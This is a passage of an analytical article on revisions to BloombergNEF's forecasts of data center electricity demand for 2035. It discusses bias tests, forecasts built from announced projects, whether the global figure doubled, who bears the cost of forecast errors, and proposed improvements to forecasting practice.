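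| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | A range for 2024 | 192 TWh, at the low end | Number of AI chips shipped |
| BNEF, December 2025 | About 40.5 GW at the end of 2025 | 47 GW | Count of existing sites |

Even the "later estimates" come from models, and they differ. For worldwide data center electricity use in 2025, the IEA estimates 485 TWh and BloombergNEF (2026) estimates 500 TWh. Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner forecasts 565 TWh in 2026, up 26% from 2025, which implies about 448 TWh in 2025.

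None of these cases tests a forecast like BNEF's for 2035. The 1999 claim extrapolated from a bad starting point, and the others covered a few years at most. BNEF published its first public forecast for 2035 in April 2025, so its record consists of revisions, apart from the 2025 figure.

### Should anyone be able to predict the next revision?

An unbiased forecast already includes everything the forecaster knows, including what it expects to learn later. If BNEF had thought in December that it would probably add 50 GW in July, it should have added some of that in December. New information can then push the forecast up or down, but the average of the possible changes, each weighted by its probability, should be zero. If *F*₁ is one forecast and *F*₂ is the next forecast for the same year:

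*expected value of (F₂ − F₁), given what was known at F₁ = 0*

A run of small increases does not prove that a forecaster is biased. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 75% chance that 120 GW will be built and a 25% chance that only 80 GW will. The unbiased forecast is 110 GW. If the answer becomes known the next year, there is a 75% chance that the analyst will raise the forecast by 10 GW and a 25% chance that the analyst will cut it by 30 GW. The average change is zero, even though a rise is three times as likely as a cut.

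BNEF's increases were large: 28 GW in December 2025 and 88 GW in July 2026. Economists test for bias by checking whether each revision helps predict the next:

*revision = a + b × previous revision + error*

For an unbiased forecast, both *a* and *b* should be zero. If *b* is positive, the forecaster is responding too slowly to news, leaving part of each adjustment to the next revision. Estimating *a* and *b* requires many pairs of revisions, and BNEF has published only one pair.

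Two increases in a row are some evidence that a forecaster is lagging, but not much. As a rough calculation, suppose an unbiased forecaster is equally likely to raise or cut its forecast, while a lagging one raises it 80% of the time during a boom. The chance of two increases in a row is then 25% for the unbiased forecaster and 64% for the lagging one. Someone who started with even odds between the two would now put the chance of a lag at 72%, and one cut in the next forecast would bring it back down to about 50%.

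BNEF's two increases also don't look like a simple lag, because the second was three times the first. A forecaster that closes half of a fixed gap with each revision makes smaller and smaller changes, such as 50 GW, then 25 GW, then 12.5 GW. Either the level BNEF was catching up to was also rising, or much of the information behind the second increase was new.

The test also assumes that the forecaster publishes an average of the possible outcomes, which BNEF may not do. In 2025, Kou and Limandibhratha called the forecast "relatively conservative" because of the obstacles developers face. If a forecaster deliberately forecasts low, its figures will tend to rise. This is harmless if users know about it, but a utility that reads the base case as an average will plan for too little demand.

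### Why a list of known projects keeps growing

Counting only known projects would produce the same pattern even if the forecaster misjudged none of them. Suppose 50 GW of data centers are open and a forecaster lists another 100 GW of projects. If it expects developers to finish half of that 100 GW by 2035, its forecast for that year is 100 GW. The table shows how the forecast changes as developers announce more projects, if the forecaster keeps the 50% rate.

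| Forecast | Newly announced | Total listed | Forecast for 2035 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100 GW | 100 GW | – |
| 2 | 40 GW | 140 GW | 120 GW | +20 GW |
| 3 | 80 GW | 220 GW | 160 GW | +40 GW |
| 4 | 80 GW | 300 GW | 200 GW | +40 GW |
| 5 | 20 GW | 320 GW | 210 GW | +10 GW |
| 6 | 0 GW | 320 GW | 210 GW | 0 GW |

Each revision equals half of the newly announced capacity, so the forecast rises faster when announcements speed up and stops rising when they stop. It falls only if developers drop projects faster than the 50% rate allows for or the tracker lowers the rate. A forecaster who had expected another 220 GW of announcements from the start would have forecast 210 GW at first and never revised it.

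BNEF attributed both of its revisions mainly to new projects, which fits this pattern. That doesn't prove that its forecasts leave out future announcements, since an unexpected surge of projects would raise any forecast.

The effect should fade as 2035 approaches. At BNEF's average pace, developers other than hyperscalers must start a project by about August 2027 to open it by the end of 2035. Projects started later will raise forecasts for 2036 and beyond rather than for 2035. BNEF's 2035 figure will then depend more on how many of the listed projects are built.

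### Did the global forecast really double?

BloombergNEF's worldwide forecast for 2035 was 1,200 TWh in April 2025 and 2,354 TWh in November 2026. The first figure probably measures growth in demand and the second measures total demand, so the forecast may not have almost doubled, as it appears to have. BloombergNEF's *New Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) describes the 1,200 TWh as "incremental" demand, although Kou and Limandibhratha present the same number as total demand. BloombergNEF describes the November figure as almost four times current use, so it is a total.

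BNEF's percentages suggest that the 1,200 TWh is much more likely to be "incremental" demand than total data center demand. The 2025 outlook gave data centers 4.5% of the world's electricity in 2035. If 1,200 TWh were 4.5%, the world would use about 26,700 TWh that year. But according to BNEF, 500 TWh was 1.9% of world demand in 2025, so the world was already using about 26,300 TWh. World demand would have to stay almost flat for ten years, while the 2025 outlook expected it to grow by 75% by 2050.

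The earlier total can be estimated in two ways. Adding the 1,200 TWh to the roughly 420 TWh that data centers used in 2024 gives about 1,620 TWh. Taking 4.5% of the world demand that BNEF now expects in 2035, about 33,900 TWh after growth of 29%, gives about 1,530 TWh.

| Basis for the April 2025 figure | April 2025 | November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 TWh is the total | 1,200 TWh | 2,354 TWh | 96% |
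| 1,200 TWh is growth since 2024 | about 1,620 TWh | 2,354 TWh | 45% |
| 4.5% of expected world demand | about 1,530 TWh | 2,354 TWh | 54% |

On a like-for-like basis, BNEF raised its global forecast by about half. The share it published rose from 4.5% to 7%, a similar increase of 56%.

This also means the 429 TWh that BNEF expected US data centers to use in 2035 would have been about 27% of the earlier world total, rather than a little over a third. If the July forecast implies about 1,170 TWh for the US, the US figure has risen by about 740 TWh and the world figure by 730 to 820 TWh. Almost all of the global revision would then come from the United States, so the global revision adds little independent evidence about whether BNEF's forecasts lag.

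BNEF may have made part of the global revision before November. Its May 2026 press release could have shown this, but it appears to contain an error. It puts data center demand in 2050 at 1,114 TWh, or 3.6% of the total, but the same sentence also puts the share at a tenth of the world's electricity. If demand grows as BNEF expects, 1,114 TWh would be 3.6% of the total in about 2030 or 2031, so the release probably gives the wrong year for that figure.

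### Catching up or chasing announcements?

The July revision could mean that BNEF's earlier forecasts were too low. Its December forecast missed existing capacity in almost every region and was near the bottom of the range for 2030. Utility Dive's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026) quotes Limandibhratha attributing the revision partly to "more data on how the market is evolving". The amount of construction under way also suggests that 78 GW in 2030 was too low.

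Or BNEF may be responding to a surge in speculative announcements, many from companies that have never built a data center, and assuming build rates that are too high for them. Inside Climate News called the projected share of electricity "insane" and compared it with the 25.7% that all US industry used in 2025. The comparison shows how much new supply the country would need, but the size of a forecast is not evidence against it.

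The two explanations lead to different expectations.

| | If BNEF is catching up | If BNEF is following speculation |
|---|---|---|
| Next revisions for 2035 | Smaller, and eventually in both directions | Up while announcements grow, then flat or down |
| Forecast for 2030 | Holds or rises | Holds, because speculative projects mostly open later |
| Early-stage projects | Become committed at about the historic rate | Stay at an early stage or lapse |
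| New deposits and fees | Remove few of the projects BNEF counts | Remove many of them |

The share of early-stage projects that become committed would be a better test of the two explanations than BNEF's next forecast, because it doesn't depend on how many new projects are announced. BNEF has published forecasts about every seven or eight months, so another could appear around March 2027. By then the freeze in Texas and new governors' promises of moratoria may have slowed announcements, and the forecast could stop rising whichever explanation is right.

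Each explanation is probably right about different years. Catching up explains the higher 2030 forecast well, because that forecast rests largely on sites that exist. It is a weaker explanation for the extra growth BNEF expects after 2030, which depends most on early-stage projects and can't be confirmed by anything that has opened so far.

### Who pays when a forecast is wrong?

If a forecast is too high, utilities and power companies build plants and lines that nobody needs, as happened after 1999. Oil & Gas Journal's *Expert forecasts need for 146,000 MW in capacity* reported that companies had announced about 160 GW of gas-fired plants for 1999 to 2003. The investment firm Raymond James thought the country needed 24 GW a year if demand grew by 3%. Developers built hundreds of unneeded plants and investors lost money, according to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins,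 2025).

Lovins links those plants to the claims about the internet's electricity use, but they had other causes too. Oil & Gas Journal also described soaring summer prices and a long decline in the industry's spare capacity, from almost 29% in 1982 to less than half that. These conditions made an exaggerated demand forecast easier to believe.

Investors bear the loss when an independent company builds a plant at its own risk. A regulated utility can usually recover the cost from its customers instead. Suppose a utility with 2.5 million customers spends $3 billion on a plant for a data center. Repayments and returns to investors come to $300 million a year. If the data center never opens and the utility can't sell the power elsewhere, each customer pays $120 a year. If the data center's developer has guaranteed 80% of the cost, each customer pays $24 a year.

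According to Lovins, credit-rating agencies warned in 2024 that households and other customers could pay a disproportionate share of the costs. The agencies thought overbuilding was most likely at utilities already short of power, because they have no surplus to use while they wait to see whether a data center opens. Srinivasan and Frick report that London Economics reached a similar conclusion about who would pay for speculative forecasts.

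If a forecast is too low, developers and AI companies are affected first, because they have to wait for power. The shortage also affects other customers by raising wholesale prices and making outages more likely. Emissions rise too when developers build and run their own gas plants to avoid the wait. BloombergNEF estimates that if developers build and run every on-site gas plant they have announced, emissions will rise by the equivalent of 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. Many of those plants are meant to be temporary, but BloombergNEF thinks their owners may find it profitable to keep running them.

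A forecast that is too high can burden customers with an unneeded power plant for decades, while one that is too low can cause a shortage that lasts until someone builds enough supply. That can take years. In May 2025, Lovins described gas turbines as sold out for more than six years. Utilities can hedge by keeping old plants open longer, which costs less to reverse than building new ones. In BloombergNEF's 2025 outlook, a third of the gas capacity that data centers would require worldwide came from existing plants that closed later or not at all.

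Planners should not necessarily build for the average forecast. If each gigawatt of shortage costs three times as much as each gigawatt of surplus, the cheapest plan on average has a 75% chance of being sufficient:

*chance of having enough = cost of shortage ÷ (cost of shortage + cost of surplus) = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%*

For example, if a utility thinks that any amount of growth between 0 and 4 GW is equally likely, its average forecast is 2 GW. But it should plan for 3 GW if a shortage is three times as costly as a surplus, and for only 1 GW if a surplus is three times as costly as a shortage. A forecaster who adds a safety margin without saying so takes the choice of margin away from the people who will pay for it, and may cause them to add a second one.

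### What would make the forecasts better?

A planner can make that calculation only if the forecaster publishes a range and says how likely it is. Smith and colleagues' 2026 report improves on their laboratory's 2024 report, which gave only a high and a low figure. The new report gives a central estimate of 649 TWh for 2030 and shows how it changes when one assumption is varied at a time. If companies install 15% fewer AI chips than expected, electricity use falls to 578 TWh. If the chips last four years instead of five, it falls to 590 TWh. If chipmakers ship 15% more custom AI chips, it rises to only 664 TWh.

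Setting all the assumptions to their favorable values, then all to their unfavorable ones, gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Smith and colleagues call this a stress test and think it unlikely that every assumption will be wrong in the same direction. But the range does not account for technological breakthroughs, market shifts or shortages of grid power.

BNEF's public summary gives an upper bound, the AI-chip scenario, but no low case. A low case would be useful because the main doubts about the forecast concern projects that may never be built.

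In December 2025 the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit for grid engineers, reviewed more than two dozen forecasts of large loads and found their methods inconsistent and opaque. According to Srinivasan and Frick, the group wants every forecast to state five assumptions about each project: its chance of completion, its opening date, the share of the requested load it will use, how fast it will grow and its load factor. These are much like the assumptions on Grid Strategies' list.

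Suppose a developer requests 1,000 MW for a campus due in 2029. The utility estimates a 60% chance that the campus will be completed, expects it to peak at 70% of the requested load, and assumes load will rise to that peak in equal steps over three years.

| Year | Expected peak load |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 1,000 MW × 60% × 70% × ⅓ = 140 MW |
| 2030 | 1,000 MW × 60% × 70% × ⅔ = 280 MW |
| 2031 onward | 1,000 MW × 60% × 70% = 420 MW |

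At an 80% load factor, the campus adds an average load of 336 MW from 2031, or about 2.9 TWh a year. A forecast that used the requested load without adjustment would show 1,000 MW in 2029, seven times this forecast's figure for that year. If every utility published these five assumptions, outsiders could see which one caused a disagreement or an error.

Checking a forecast against one made by a different method can catch errors that the first method misses. EPRI compared its project-based scenarios with Berkeley Lab's 2024 projection, which was based on shipments of chips and other equipment, and found the two roughly consistent through 2028. This check is most useful in the near term, because a chip forecast for 2033 involves guesses about the market, as a project list does about developers.

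The consulting firm E3 combines several of these ideas in a December 2025 report, *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers*. According to Srinivasan and Frick, the report recommends starting from a verified baseline and modeling diverse scenarios. BNEF's undercount shows why the baseline matters. The report also recommends accounting for electricity rates and for programs that pay customers to use less power when supply is short. A data center that can cut its use on the hottest afternoons adds less to peak demand, so the utility needs fewer new plants even if the forecast of total energy use is unchanged.

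Electricity rates can also limit the damage from forecasting errors that no method will prevent. Lovins proposes that state regulators require developers to guarantee their power payments with bonds or insurance. An insurer would charge more to cover a speculative campus than one with a creditworthy tenant, and its premium would give forecasters an outside estimate of the risk. This would work best for large projects with few backers, and less well for a utility whose many data centers all depend on the same AI companies.

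Finally, forecasters should publish how their old forecasts turned out. BNEF did this for 2025, region by region, and Smith and colleagues compared their new figures with their laboratory's earlier range. The Energy Systems Integration Group recommends a shared national database of forecasts, which would make such comparisons routine. For a project-based forecast, the most informative record would show how many of each year's early-stage projects were later committed, started, finished or dropped. BNEF could begin with its April 2025 list and publish the first results now, although at its average pace a project just starting then would not open until mid-2032.
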